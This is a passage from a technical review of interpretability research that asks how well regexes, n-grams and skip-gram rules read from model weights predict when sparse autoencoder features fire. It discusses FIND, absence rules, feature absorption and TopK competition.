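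A family is also a much easier target than a single feature, because a rule for it doesn't have to find rare events. The families have between 31 and 439 members, with a median of 115. On average, about 116 of the autoencoder's features are active on each token, so the average family has 0.9 firings per token, or more than 450 in a document of 512 tokens. The clustering ignores the sign of the correlations, so it can put features that tend to occur in opposite kinds of text into the same family, and their counts then partly cancel out.

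The regexes often fail to distinguish between families. Five of the 128 families share the regex `\b[A-Z][a-z]+\b`, which matches capitalised words, and three share `\d`. A shared regex may rank documents well for each family, but it can't describe how those families differ. Lu and colleagues list all 128 regexes but report only average scores, so the best and worst descriptions are unknown.

Lu and colleagues wanted patterns that would be useful on any text, so they told Claude to use punctuation, capitalisation, layout and programming keywords, and banned ordinary English words, topical vocabulary and word endings. The ban put the regexes at a disadvantage. For example, Claude could not have written "don't stop", the obvious regex for the "stop" feature. During revision, Claude was also given a reference score based on the family's own tokens. Publishing those scores would show how much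 the ban lowers the regexes' scores. Even without the ban, a regex could describe a topic only by listing its words. Semantic regexes avoid this but need a language model to apply them.

Routers that used the regexes chose models with an average accuracy of 76.43% on four benchmarks, compared with 76.41% for the best neural alternative. This is evidence that document-level counts are useful for routing, but little evidence of how well a regex can simulate a feature. To test that, the procedure could be adapted so that Claude writes a regex for one feature at a time and the program returns the regex's F1 on continuous text, along with examples of false alarms and misses.

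### Code for functions with a known answer

With real features, a low score may mean that the writer failed or that no simple rule exists. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) removed this ambiguity by testing language models on functions whose definitions the researchers knew. The benchmark includes 1,000 functions on numbers and 1,000 on strings of characters. The language model can't see a function's definition, but it can run the function on any inputs it chooses. It then describes the function in English and in Python code.

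Schwettmann and colleagues score the code by running it. For string functions, they check whether it gives exactly the same output as the real function on ten test inputs. For numeric functions, they divide the code's mean squared error on inputs from −128 to 128 by the real function's mean square, and a result below 0.1 counts as a success. GPT-4's code succeeded for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions.

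Its English descriptions of the string functions seemed far better, with a success rate of 82%. A second language model reads each description and picks the matching example out of three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Suppose a function reverses a word and then replaces each "a" with "b", turning "apple" into "elppb". The description "reverses the word" is probably enough for the second model to pick this example over "APPLE" and "appld", but code that only reverses the word gives the wrong output. Schwettmann and colleagues note that vague descriptions and small errors matter less in the English test. This is a good reason to prefer explanations that a computer can run.

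Running the code is a lenient test if the score averages over too many easy cases. One numeric function stays near 9.7 for low inputs and drops to 0.7 when the input reaches about 6. GPT-4 tried every whole number from −50 to 50, and the results included the drop, but its code puts the drop between −6 and 0. The code is right almost everywhere else, so its error is only about 0.04 and it would count as a success. Plain accuracy has the same weakness for rare features.

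These success rates are from 2023, and current models would probably do much better. Schwettmann and colleagues also regard the benchmark as a test of necessary but not sufficient skills, because its functions are artificial. However, newer models may still do better when given examples to start from. Some of the benchmark's functions imitate a neuron that responds to a concept by returning a high value for related words. GPT-4 identified 56% of these concepts when it had to think of its own test words, and 89% when it started from ten given words, two of them related to the concept. Language models tended to begin with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. Guessing inputs for a feature that fires on one token in 2,600 would be even harder, so a model that writes patterns for such features should start from texts in which they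 fire.

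## What do rules read from the model's weights add to rules fitted to examples?

N2G, hand-written rules and regexes from a language model all start from texts in which a feature fires. Rules can also come from the model's weights, which determine how the model responds to every possible text, including words that never appear in the examples and words that keep a feature from firing. Friedman and colleagues extracted rules from the weights of GPT-2 small. Their results suggest that weights are most useful for finding conditions that firing examples can't show, such as a word that suppresses a feature. The rules still need testing on text, and they work as pattern-based simulators only in the first layer.

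### How attention splits into pairs of features

Friedman and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. From the model's vector at each token, a head computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and a better match gives a token a larger share of the attention. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares:

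$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, W_V x_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_i)}{\sum_{l \le t} \exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_l)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's vector at token $i$, $y_t$ is the head's output at the current token $t$, and the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the queries, keys and values. The attention shares $\alpha_{t,i}$ add up to 1, so one token can gain attention only if others lose some.

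The method uses two kinds of sparse autoencoder. A publicly available one splits the vectors that enter the head into 24,576 input features. Friedman and colleagues trained another for each head, which splits the head's output into 2,048 output features. They then explain each output feature in terms of input features. Let $z_{i,k}$ be the activation of input feature $k$ at token $i$, $d_k$ the feature's decoder direction, and $u$ the encoder vector of the output feature. Leaving out constant offsets and whatever the first autoencoder fails to reconstruct, the output feature's activation is

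$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i} \sum_k z_{i,k}\, V(k)\Big), \qquad V(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u.$$

The exponent that determines the attention from token $t$ to token $i$ splits in a similar way:

$$\sum_{j,k} z_{t,j}\, z_{i,k}\, A(j,k), \qquad A(j,k) = d_j^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k.$$

The *value score* $V(k)$ measures how much input feature $k$ raises or lowers the output feature when a token with feature $k$ receives attention. The *attention score* $A(j,k)$ measures how strongly a token with feature $j$ attends to a token with feature $k$. Both scores come from the model's weights alone. If both are high, the output feature should fire on a token with feature $j$ that follows a token with feature $k$. This is the skip-gram rule "$k$ … $j$". In the first layer, most input features correspond to particular tokens, so the rule becomes a pair of words.

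### The rule "If … then"

One output feature of a first-layer head fires on "then" after an earlier "If". The table shows some of its highest-scoring pairs, with the product of the two scores added.

| Key (earlier token) | Value score | Query (current token) | Attention score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | 0.139 | then | 0.132 | 0.018 |
| If | 0.139 | Then | 0.089 | 0.012 |
| If | 0.139 | you | 0.088 | 0.012 |
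| Both | 0.108 | én | 0.076 | 0.008 |

The simulator predicts that the feature fires if at least one pair on its list matches and both of that pair's scores are positive. In "If you're cold, then close the window", it predicts a firing on "then". If the list includes every pair in the table, it also predicts one on "you", because the size of the scores no longer matters once a pair is on the list.

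The simulator would also match "then" if the "If" was in an earlier, unrelated sentence. For the "stop" feature, matching across that distance was a mistake. Here it may be correct, because a head in the first layer has access only to tokens and their positions. A full stop between the two words can affect the head's output only if the head attends to it.

For the key "Both", the highest-scoring queries include two labeled "pos69" and "pos81", which apparently stand for positions in the text. The test texts are only 64 tokens long, so rules with these two queries can never apply in the test. The weights don't show which combinations of key and query occur in practice.

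### Choosing among 600 million pairs

With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible query-key pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues take the 100 keys with the highest value scores and then, for each key, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs in one of two ways.

The weight-based ranking uses the product of the two scores, so it needs no text. The gradient-based ranking multiplies each attention score by a factor $m_{j,k}$, which equals 1, and measures how much the output feature's activation would change if the factor changed slightly. It averages this over a small set of training texts. For a text in which the output feature is active, the derivative works out as

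$$\frac{\partial\,\text{activation}}{\partial m_{j,k}} = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\,(v_i - \bar v)\; z_{t,j}\, z_{i,k}\, A(j,k).$$

Here $v_i = \sum_k z_{i,k} V(k)$ is the total contribution that token $i$ would make with full attention, and $\bar v$ is the attention-weighted average of these contributions. A pair scores zero if its two features never fire together in the training texts, which removes rules like "Both … pos69". But if one token already receives nearly all the attention, its $v_i$ almost equals $\bar v$, so the pair that explains the firing can score close to zero.

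The gradient-based method therefore isn't purely a reading of the weights. The weights propose the rules, and examples help to choose among them.

### The test and its results

Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 output features per head, excluding any that were active in fewer than about 100 of 50,000 texts. For each feature, they took the 100 texts with the highest activations, each cut off at the token where the feature was most active, and 100 random texts where its activation was zero. They used half of each group to choose the rules and half to test them. The paper's appendix describes 150 texts of each type split three ways, but in both versions the test uses 50 texts where the feature is active and 50 where it is not.

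The paper presents the results as curves, with the number of pairs ranging from around ten to around a thousand:

- **Recall** rises as the simulator gets more pairs. The gradient-based ranking reaches a higher recall with fewer pairs than the weight-based one.
- **Precision** is lower with the gradient-based ranking. A simulator that predicts no firings gets a precision of 1 by convention, which may favour weight-based lists full of pairs that never occur.
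- **F1** ranges from roughly 0.1 to roughly 0.8, depending on the layer and the number of pairs. Higher layers generally score worse and need more pairs.

According to the abstract, around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. The curves don't establish this, because they show averages over features and the paper doesn't define which scores count as "well".

Like other balanced tests, this test overstates precision, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that it favours recall. Longer lists make the problem worse, because each extra pair can only add matches.

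A more basic limitation in later layers is that the pairs consist of input features rather than words, and finding out whether an input feature is active requires running the model up to that layer. The F1 scores for those layers therefore measure how well pairs of features predict another feature, which is a different task from predicting it from text. Friedman and colleagues suggest replacing each input feature with rules from the layer below, which would give longer patterns such as "a … b … c". If a feature needs 100 pairs, and each feature in a pair needs 100 rules of its own, the full list for that one feature would contain a million combinations. In GPT-2 small the list would also be incomplete, because the layers of neurons between the attention layers change the features too.

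### Words that suppress a feature

An *absence rule* describes a feature that would fire on a pattern but stays silent, or fires more weakly, if another word is present. One first-layer feature fires on "com" after "://", so it seems to detect the ends of web addresses. But it doesn't fire on "http://twitter.com". The weights explain why:

| Key | Value score | Attention score from "com" |
|---|---|---|
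| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The word "twitter" has a higher attention score than "://", so it draws attention away from "://". Suppose, in a made-up example, that each input feature has an activation of 10 on its token. The exponents are then 10 × 10 × 0.079 = 7.9 for "://" and 9.7 for "twitter", so each "twitter" gets about six times as much attention as "://".

| Copies of "twitter" | Attention on "://" | Activation on "com" |
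|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.19 |
| 1 | 14% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 5% | 0 |

The first copy removes most of the activation, almost entirely by diverting attention. Even if the value score for "twitter" were zero, the activation would fall to 0.17. The negative value score matters only later, when it pushes the total below zero and turns the feature off.

A regex can include this exception. For example, `^(?!.*twitter).*://.*com$`, when run on the text up to each token, matches if that text ends in "com", has "://" somewhere before that and doesn't contain "twitter".

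The skip-grams in a single attention layer compete for attention, so Elhage and colleagues' description of the layer as a collection of skip-grams needs qualification. Two competing heads can compute something that no sum of independent skip-grams can. Suppose the letter Q should trigger a response after "AC" or "BD" but not after "AD" or "BC". Each of the four earlier letters appears in one string that should trigger the response and one that shouldn't, so no letter is informative alone. But one head can respond to "C … Q" unless B draws its attention away, and another can respond to "D … Q" unless A does. Together, the two heads produce the correct response for all four strings.

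### Why firing examples can't show an absence rule

If "twitter" silences the URL feature, the texts in which the feature fires won't contain "twitter", but they will also lack thousands of other words that have no effect on it. Suppose "twitter" appears in 10% of the texts that match "://  … com". Even if it had no effect, the probability that 16 random firings would all lack it is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. Collecting more firings helps only a little, because most words are rare enough to be missing from a large sample too.

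N2G also fails to record a suppressing word when the feature fires despite it. Replacing the word with padding raises the activation, so N2G's formula gives the word a negative importance. N2G keeps only words with a high positive importance, so it turns this one into a wildcard.

The useful evidence for absence rules is in texts that match the pattern but don't activate the feature. Random negatives rarely match the pattern, so absence rules can't do much to raise a simulator's score on the balanced test. A better way to find these rules from examples is to run the skip-gram over a large amount of text and look for words that are common among its false alarms. This doesn't require the weights, but they can supply a list of candidate words.

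Friedman and colleagues tested in two ways whether what they call distractors lower a feature's activation. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the examples that contain a skip-gram also contain its distractor, and these have lower activations on average. This is only a correlation, since texts with the distractor may differ in other respects. They also ran an experiment on the first layer, where they began texts containing the skip-gram with one to four copies of a word that triggers the distractor. The average activation fell as they added copies.

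The experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the text directly. But any added word takes some attention and moves the other words to later positions. If attention were spread evenly over 64 tokens, four neutral words would reduce each token's share by about 6%. A comparison with neutral words would show how much of the drop is due to the distractor itself, but the paper doesn't describe one.

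### How common are absence rules?

The paper gives three figures, which appear to count different groups:

| Part of the paper | Share with a distractor | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | over a fourth | features in the first layer |
| Introduction | over a third | features with a skip-gram rule, probably also in the first layer |
| Results | a majority | features with a skip-gram rule, across all layers |

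The figures are compatible, since any share over a third is also over a fourth. The appendix shows, layer by layer, that distractors become more common in higher layers, so a majority overall is consistent with a lower share in the first layer. The definitions also differ slightly, because the results section starts from the key with the highest value score, while the appendix starts from the pair with the highest product of scores.

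All three figures count features for which the weights contain a possible distractor, meaning a key with a negative value score that attracts more attention than the main key. They don't show that the distractor actually suppresses the feature. The condition is easy to meet. If five of the 24,576 input features attract more attention than the main key, and their value scores are positive or negative at random, the chance that at least one is negative is 97%. That input feature may never occur in the same text as the skip-gram.

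The condition also misses some real distractors. As the "twitter" calculation shows, a word can suppress a feature by taking attention, even if its value score is zero or slightly positive. The figures are therefore more reliable as evidence that competition for attention is widespread than as an estimate of how many features need an absence rule.

### Rules that depend on counts

A feature can also depend on how often a word occurs. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature whose activation tends to be higher when "games" appears several times. Attention can produce this effect if the first token of the text absorbs whatever attention the other tokens don't attract. For example, if the first token attracts four times as much attention as one "games" and all other tokens attract none, then one, two and three copies of "games" receive 20%, 33% and 43% of the attention in total. If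 the autoencoder's offset keeps the feature at zero until this share exceeds 30%, the feature fires only from the second "games" onwards.

Two keys with opposite value scores can implement a comparison. If "(" and ")" attract equal attention and have value scores of the same size but opposite signs, the output is positive only when more brackets have opened than closed. A short program with a counter can make the same comparison, though a regex can't.

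The evidence for counting rules is limited. Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few examples, and for "games" they show texts with higher activations but don't show a threshold at which the feature switches on. Their simulator doesn't count matches, since it predicts that the feature fires if there is at least one matching pair.

Skip-gram rules also can't handle cases where one input feature determines where a head attends and another determines what it outputs. For example, when a feature fires because the previous token is an adjective, position determines where the head attends and the adjective determines what it outputs. A skip-gram would allow the adjective anywhere earlier in the text, so an n-gram with a wildcard describes this feature better.

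### Weights and examples beyond GPT-2 small

Weights can also provide token lists for features outside attention heads. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared each feature's encoder vector with the vector the model assigns to each token in its vocabulary. The best matches are the tokens that should activate the feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the earliest layers had a coherent list, such as variants of one word, but almost none did after the first third of the model. Liu and Deng tested whether the lists were coherent, but not how precisely they predict when the feature fires.

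Their experiments on attention more directly support reading rules from weights. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they used weights to identify features that should concentrate a token's attention on a few targets. They then removed each feature on the text that activated it most. The typical effect on attention was at least 43 times that of removing a comparable feature active at the same place. Scores between pairs of features can therefore identify real effects in models much larger than GPT-2 small, at least where the features are strongly active.

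*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* aims to extract whole programs instead of separate rules. RASP is a family of programming languages for describing how transformers process sequences. The method rewrites a trained transformer's computations as a RASP program and removes the parts that don't affect its behaviour.

Programs can also come from examples. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python programs that predict a head's attention from the text alone. Claude received a summary of the strongest attention weights in a set of simple stories and revised each program once after seeing its errors. Unlike skip-grams between input features, these programs can run without the model at any layer. For GPT-2 small, the best program for each head, usually one written for a different head, had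 an average intersection over union of 69% with the real attention.

A program can have a high overlap with a head's attention and still miss the connections that matter to a feature. Many of GPT-2 small's heads attend mostly to the first token. If a head gives that token 80% of its attention and a program gives it 100%, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%, although the program misses every other connection. An "If … then" rule could depend entirely on the remaining 20%. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads in TinyLlama with their programs, starting with the best matches. Until they had replaced about a quarter of all heads, the model predicted text no better than it did with those heads deleted. The programs also predict only where a head attends, so simulating an output feature would still require the value scores.

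## Which features do simple patterns capture, which do they miss, and why?

Simple patterns work well when a feature depends on the form of a few nearby tokens (such as their spelling, script or order), but badly when it depends on meaning or a long stretch of context. Some failures also come from the autoencoder. A feature can fail to fire on a text that fits its description perfectly because another feature fires in its place, and a rule that describes only the concept can't predict this.

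### Features that suit a pattern

The table gives an example of each kind of feature or neuron that patterns capture well. Two come from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of spelling in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

| Kind | What the feature or neuron responds to | Pattern | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | "short", "SHORT" and other variants | token list | Chanin and colleagues |
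| Spelling | tokens that start with a capital L | `^ ?L`, run on each token | Chanin and colleagues |
| Fixed phrase | "stop" in "don't stop" or "can't stop" | n-gram | Bills and colleagues |
| Punctuation | any token after a comma | n-gram with a wildcard | Gurnee and colleagues |
| Layout | the first token of a text | absolute position | Gao and colleagues |
| Code syntax | import statements in Go | n-grams with wildcards | Foote and colleagues |
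| Numerals | single digits in base64 strings | digit token next to base64 characters | Bricken and colleagues |
| Scripts | Arabic | Unicode ranges | Bricken and colleagues |

Token patterns work well for words and fixed phrases because these have only a few written forms. They also work well for code because the keywords and their order are fixed, so an import statement can't be reworded. Numbers and writing systems allow unlimited strings but use few characters, so a short character class covers them.

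Simple patterns also work better when a feature depends on nearby tokens. In a small two-layer model, one feature fires on the apostrophe that opens a value in a Python dictionary, as in `{'name': '`. Most of its input from the first attention layer comes from a head that attends to the token `':` just before the apostrophe, and much less to anything further back. A two-token n-gram therefore contains most of what the head uses.

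Even spelling features depend on tokens rather than words. The autoencoder with the capital L feature also has a lower-case l feature, which fires on "la" in the middle of "naplaćuje" because the tokenizer starts a new token there. A regex for words that begin with "l" would miss this firing.

### How many features have a surface rule?

The closest thing to a count comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*. They drew 1,000 random features from an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on single tokens of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. For each feature, a language model read ten excerpts with strong activations, each from a different document, and chose one of three labels:

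- **No rule:** no reusable rule covers at least six excerpts.
- **Surface rule:** a single rule about form, such as an exact token, a fixed phrase, punctuation or code spelling, explains at least eight.
- **Concept:** a coherent meaning or function is the best explanation for at least six.

A feature counted as "high-level" if it had a concept and no surface rule was sufficient. Of the 1,000 features, 172 (17.2%) qualified. The other 828 include features with a surface rule and features with no rule at all. Wang and colleagues don't report these two groups separately, so the share with a sufficient surface rule could be anything up to 82.8%.

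Even a separate count would be weak evidence of how well these rules predict activations. A rule that explains eight of ten strong excerpts has good recall on strong firings, but the test includes no text where the feature is inactive, so it can't measure false positives.

The share of high-level features also depends on what the autoencoder has to reconstruct. When Wang and colleagues trained one on vectors averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, 34.8% of its features passed. Dooms and Wilhelm's lookup table had a similar effect because the features no longer had to represent common tokens.

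A word list can even describe a feature better than the concept the feature seems to represent. Wang and colleagues searched two token-level autoencoders for the feature that best detects backtracking, where someone revises a plan after hitting an obstacle. They set each feature's cut-off so that at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents exceeded it. A language model then rewrote 100 test passages to keep the backtracking but remove cue words such as "wait".

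Both token-level features detected fewer than 5% of the rewritten passages, no better than their false alarm rate on ordinary text. A feature from the passage-level autoencoder detected 66%. The test disadvantaged the token-level features because the rewriting deliberately removed words that had activated them. But their low detection rates suggest that they had been detecting those words, so a rule such as "fires on *wait*" may predict them better than "fires on backtracking".

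### Where patterns fail

Each kind of failure affects the scores differently, and a richer pattern can repair only some of them.

| What the feature depends on | Main cost to a simple pattern | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended category of meaning | recall | longer lists, with slow gains |
| Topic of a long passage | precision or recall | a program that counts topical words |
| Several unrelated triggers | recall | a separate pattern for each trigger |
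| Repeated sequence | recall | regex with a backreference |
| Conditions that change its strength | explained variance | a strength for each pattern |
| Another feature that takes over | precision | a list of exceptions |
| Competition for a place in the top k | precision | a different activation function |

Suppressing words and conditions on counts also lower precision, because a rule that ignores them fires too often.

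A token list for a category of meaning misses every member not on the list. Suppose a category has 10,000 members and each member's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words in general. The 100 most common members then account for 53% of all occurrences, and the 1,000 most common for 76%, so making the list ten times longer adds only 23 percentage points of recall. A longer list may also lower precision, because many words have other meanings. The neuron for places in Japan that Gurnee and colleagues describe is an easier case than most, because a gazetteer already lists many of the names.

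Simple patterns do poorly at capturing features that depend on topic or long context. For example, one feature of a small one-layer model fires on the word "is", mainly in passages about theology or politics. The rule "fires on *is*" catches nearly all of these firings, but its precision is low because most passages containing "is" are about something else. Requiring a particular earlier word, as in the skip-gram "soul … is", raises precision but misses firings in passages without that word.

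The model's weights suggest a better rule. One attention head responds to "is" itself, while another responds to words that indicate the topic, such as "spirit", "Plato" and "mythology". A short program could imitate this by giving each topical word a score and predicting that the feature fires on "is" when the scores in the preceding text add up to more than a threshold. But someone would still have to list the topical words, and that category is open-ended too.

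A regex can easily combine a feature's unrelated triggers, since `A|B` matches either one, but finding all of them is difficult. If a second trigger causes 5% of the feature's firings, a random sample of 16 firings misses it 44% of the time.

The same one-layer model has a feature that seems to fire only on the token `('`, an opening bracket and quotation mark common in Python code, because all its strongest examples contain this token. Researchers then used the model's weights to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would contribute to the feature. `('` came first, but the Hindi character "ह" also ranked near the top. When they ran the model on text containing this character, the feature responded to it, though less than to `('`.

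The response was measured before the autoencoder's offset and ReLU were applied, so it is not an ordinary activation. The character is also so rare in English text and code that ignoring it would hardly change the rule's recall there. But the claim that the feature responds only to `('` would still be wrong, and the rule might miss many firings on Hindi text.

The weights also suggested that the word "Illustration" would raise the feature's activation through one of the attention heads, but it had no apparent effect in the first texts the researchers tried.

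**Repeated sequences.** Foote and colleagues found a neuron that responds to repetition of the form "ab…ab", whatever the tokens are. An n-gram list covers only the pairs in its examples, so it has low recall on new text. The regex `\b(\w+ \w+)\b.* \1$`, run on the text up to each word, matches whenever the last two words have already appeared in that order, as in "the red fox saw the red".

Common phrases would reduce the regex's precision if the neuron ignores them. If "of the" makes up one in 200 word pairs, it appears about five times in a thousand words, and the regex matches it every time after the first. Requiring three repeated words would remove many of these matches but would also miss shorter repetitions.

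A regex can also describe the feature that Gao and colleagues found for tokens that break a repeated sequence. The pattern `\b(\w+ \w+) (\w+)\b.* \1 (?!\2\b)\w+$` matches "one two three, one two five" because "five" appears where "three" did before. Like the first regex, it would also match whenever a common pair of words is repeated with a different word after it.

**Varying strength.** A pattern can match all the right tokens without predicting how strongly the feature fires on each. Another feature of the one-layer model fires on "is" after "it", especially if punctuation comes first:

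| Text | Activation on the last word |
|---|---|
| . It is | 1.90 |
| It is | 1.82 |
| , it is | 1.73 |
| then it is | 1.39 |
| . It are | 0.15 |

The regex `\b[Ii]t is$` matches the first four texts. Their activations are so similar that predicting the same value for each would explain about 99% of the variance, by the formula for rare features with a perfect yes/no rule. Real texts probably vary more than these short prompts.

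Some of the variation would be hard to put into a rule. For example, the word fragment "stitial" before "it is" gives an activation of 1.52, which is higher than "then" gives. The regex's errors also depend on the firing threshold. At a threshold of zero, the regex misses "It are". At 1.5, "It are" no longer counts as a firing, but "then it is" becomes a false alarm.

### When a more specific feature takes over

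Chanin and colleagues call this failure *feature absorption*. A feature seems to represent a general concept but doesn't activate on certain examples of it, because a more specific feature represents the concept there. A rule that correctly describes the concept therefore wrongly predicts that the general feature will activate on those examples.

They studied first letters because a word's first letter is not open to dispute. Their prompts contain examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and end with a new word whose first letter the model must give. For each letter, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's vector at the new word. They then looked for the autoencoder feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. In every autoencoder, the letter features had a lower average F1 than the probes.

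In one autoencoder for layer 3, feature 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. F1 stays the same when the prediction and the target are swapped, so the rule "starts with S" also scores 0.81 as a predictor of the feature. This result comes from spelling prompts with single-token words, so the rule's score on ordinary text could be quite different.

On "short", feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead of feature 6510. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe as 6510's. But 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's vector.

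To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero and measured the model's output score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Zeroing feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other feature had an effect well below 0.5. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from 1085's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore still has the information that "short" starts with S, but it comes from a feature that seems to represent only one word.

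#### Why training favours absorption

Autoencoders learn this because it makes their codes sparser. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", with both of length one and at right angles. The model's vector for "short" is then $f_1+f_2$. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of $f_1$ the "short" feature absorbs. The "starts with S" feature fires with strength $1-\delta$, the "short" feature fires with strength 1, and its decoder direction becomes $f_2+\delta f_1$. The reconstruction is

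$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2+\delta f_1) = f_1+f_2,$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. If a share $p$ of tokens are "short" and a share $q$ are other words with S, the average sum of the activations is

$$p\,(2-\delta)+q.$$

A standard autoencoder is trained with a penalty proportional to this sum. The penalty is lowest at $\delta=1$, where the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short".

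In the proof, the decoder direction of the "short" feature grows longer as $\delta$ rises. Many autoencoders fix this length at one, so the feature must fire with strength $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to compensate. The two activations on "short" then sum to $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Absorption lowers the penalty in this case too, but by less.

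Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data. They trained a small autoencoder on four known directions, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the directions appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer directions appear only with the common one, and the feature for the common direction stopped firing whenever that rarer one was present. A rule that predicts that this feature fires whenever the common direction is present would therefore have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.80.

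Absorption can also be partial. When the common direction varied in strength, its feature sometimes still fired alongside the rarer one, but at 0.22 instead of 1. A rule that predicts a firing there is right if any activation above zero counts as firing, but wrong if the threshold is half the maximum. Absorption doesn't require a penalty on activations, since a BatchTopK autoencoder without one showed the same pattern. That autoencoder can have only a limited number of active features, so absorbing one lets it use another to improve the reconstruction.

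#### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues define the *absorption rate* as the number of clear cases of absorption divided by the number of tokens whose letter the probe identifies correctly. A clear case meets three conditions:

1. The probe identifies the letter, but the letter's main feature is silent. If several features share a letter, as with upper- and lower-case L, all of them must be silent.
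2. The feature with the largest effect on the model's answer points at least slightly in the probe's direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.025.
3. Its effect exceeds that of the next feature by at least 1.0.

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of published ones. Wider and sparser autoencoders had higher rates. The measure probably undercounts, because it excludes partial absorption and absorption by several features at once. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

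Absorption affects N2G patterns and general rules differently, so the effect of width and sparsity need not conflict with the N2G results of Gao and colleagues, whose patterns worked better for larger and sparser autoencoders. N2G builds its patterns from real firings, so it wouldn't normally add "short" to the patterns for feature 6510, which never fires on that word. It could describe feature 1085 with a token list. A general rule such as `^ ?[Ss]` covers S words that no example contains, but it wrongly predicts firing on every absorbed word.

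A regex can include exceptions. For example, `^ ?(?!short$)[Ss]` matches tokens that start with S, except `short`. But the letter alone doesn't determine which words to exclude. That depends on which other features the autoencoder has learned, so a different autoencoder for the same layer may need a different list. To find the exceptions, as with suppressing words, one would look through the general rule's false alarms on a large text.

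Later work has changed the measure and the meaning of the term. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), the benchmark SAEBench measures each feature's contribution to the probe's direction instead of deleting features. This method works more consistently across layers but doesn't show that the model uses the contribution.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes a "soft" form of absorption, in which both features fire but the general one fires more weakly when the specific one fires more strongly. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested groups of features to reconstruct the vector, reduce complete absorption but remain prone to the soft form. A rule that predicts only whether a feature's activation is above zero might therefore be more accurate on these autoencoders, but predictions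 of how strongly the feature fires would still be off.

*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean that the autoencoder represents "apple", "banana" and "pear" by a shared fruit direction instead of giving each its own feature. A pattern would then have to match one longer list of tokens, with no exceptions. Absorption rates are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same definition.

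*Tree SAE* (2026) describes a related problem with independent concepts. An autoencoder may learn one feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle", because activating one feature is sparser than activating two. An n-gram can easily describe the combined feature. But if the autoencoder also has a feature for "red" that doesn't fire on red triangles, the rule "fires on *red*" will wrongly predict that it does.

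### Competition for the active places

A TopK autoencoder computes a score for every feature and keeps only the $k$ highest. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three features score 3.0, 1.2 and 1.1 on a token, so the feature with 1.2 fires. If a change elsewhere in the text raises the third score to 1.3, the feature with 1.2 no longer fires, even though its own score is the same. A pattern for this feature would still match, producing a false positive. To avoid this error, a rule based only on the text would also have to predict the scores of the competing features.

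In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how often features stop firing when a text is paraphrased. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the share of its firings that persist after a paraphrase. They trained autoencoders of three sizes for layer 8 of GPT-2, each with three values of $k$, and repeated every combination three times. The table shows the averages for rare features, along with the share of texts in which the last feature selected and the first one rejected had scores less than 0.01 apart.

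| Features kept ($k$) | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a near tie at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Average sensitivity varied little with the total number of features. It was 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 for autoencoders with 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features. Common features had much higher sensitivity, at least 0.956 in the smallest and largest settings.

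Features were much more likely to keep firing after a paraphrase if their scores had been well above the cut-off. In the group closest to the cut-off, 94.1% of firings disappeared after the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group furthest from it. For example, one feature ranked last of the 128 selected, only 0.022 above the cut-off, and dropped to rank 155 after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content.

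These figures don't directly measure a pattern's precision. Huang and colleagues averaged the model's vectors over each text and ran the autoencoder on the average, whereas a pattern predicts whether a feature fires on each token. Even their "rare" features fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, far more often than a feature that fires on one token in 2,600.

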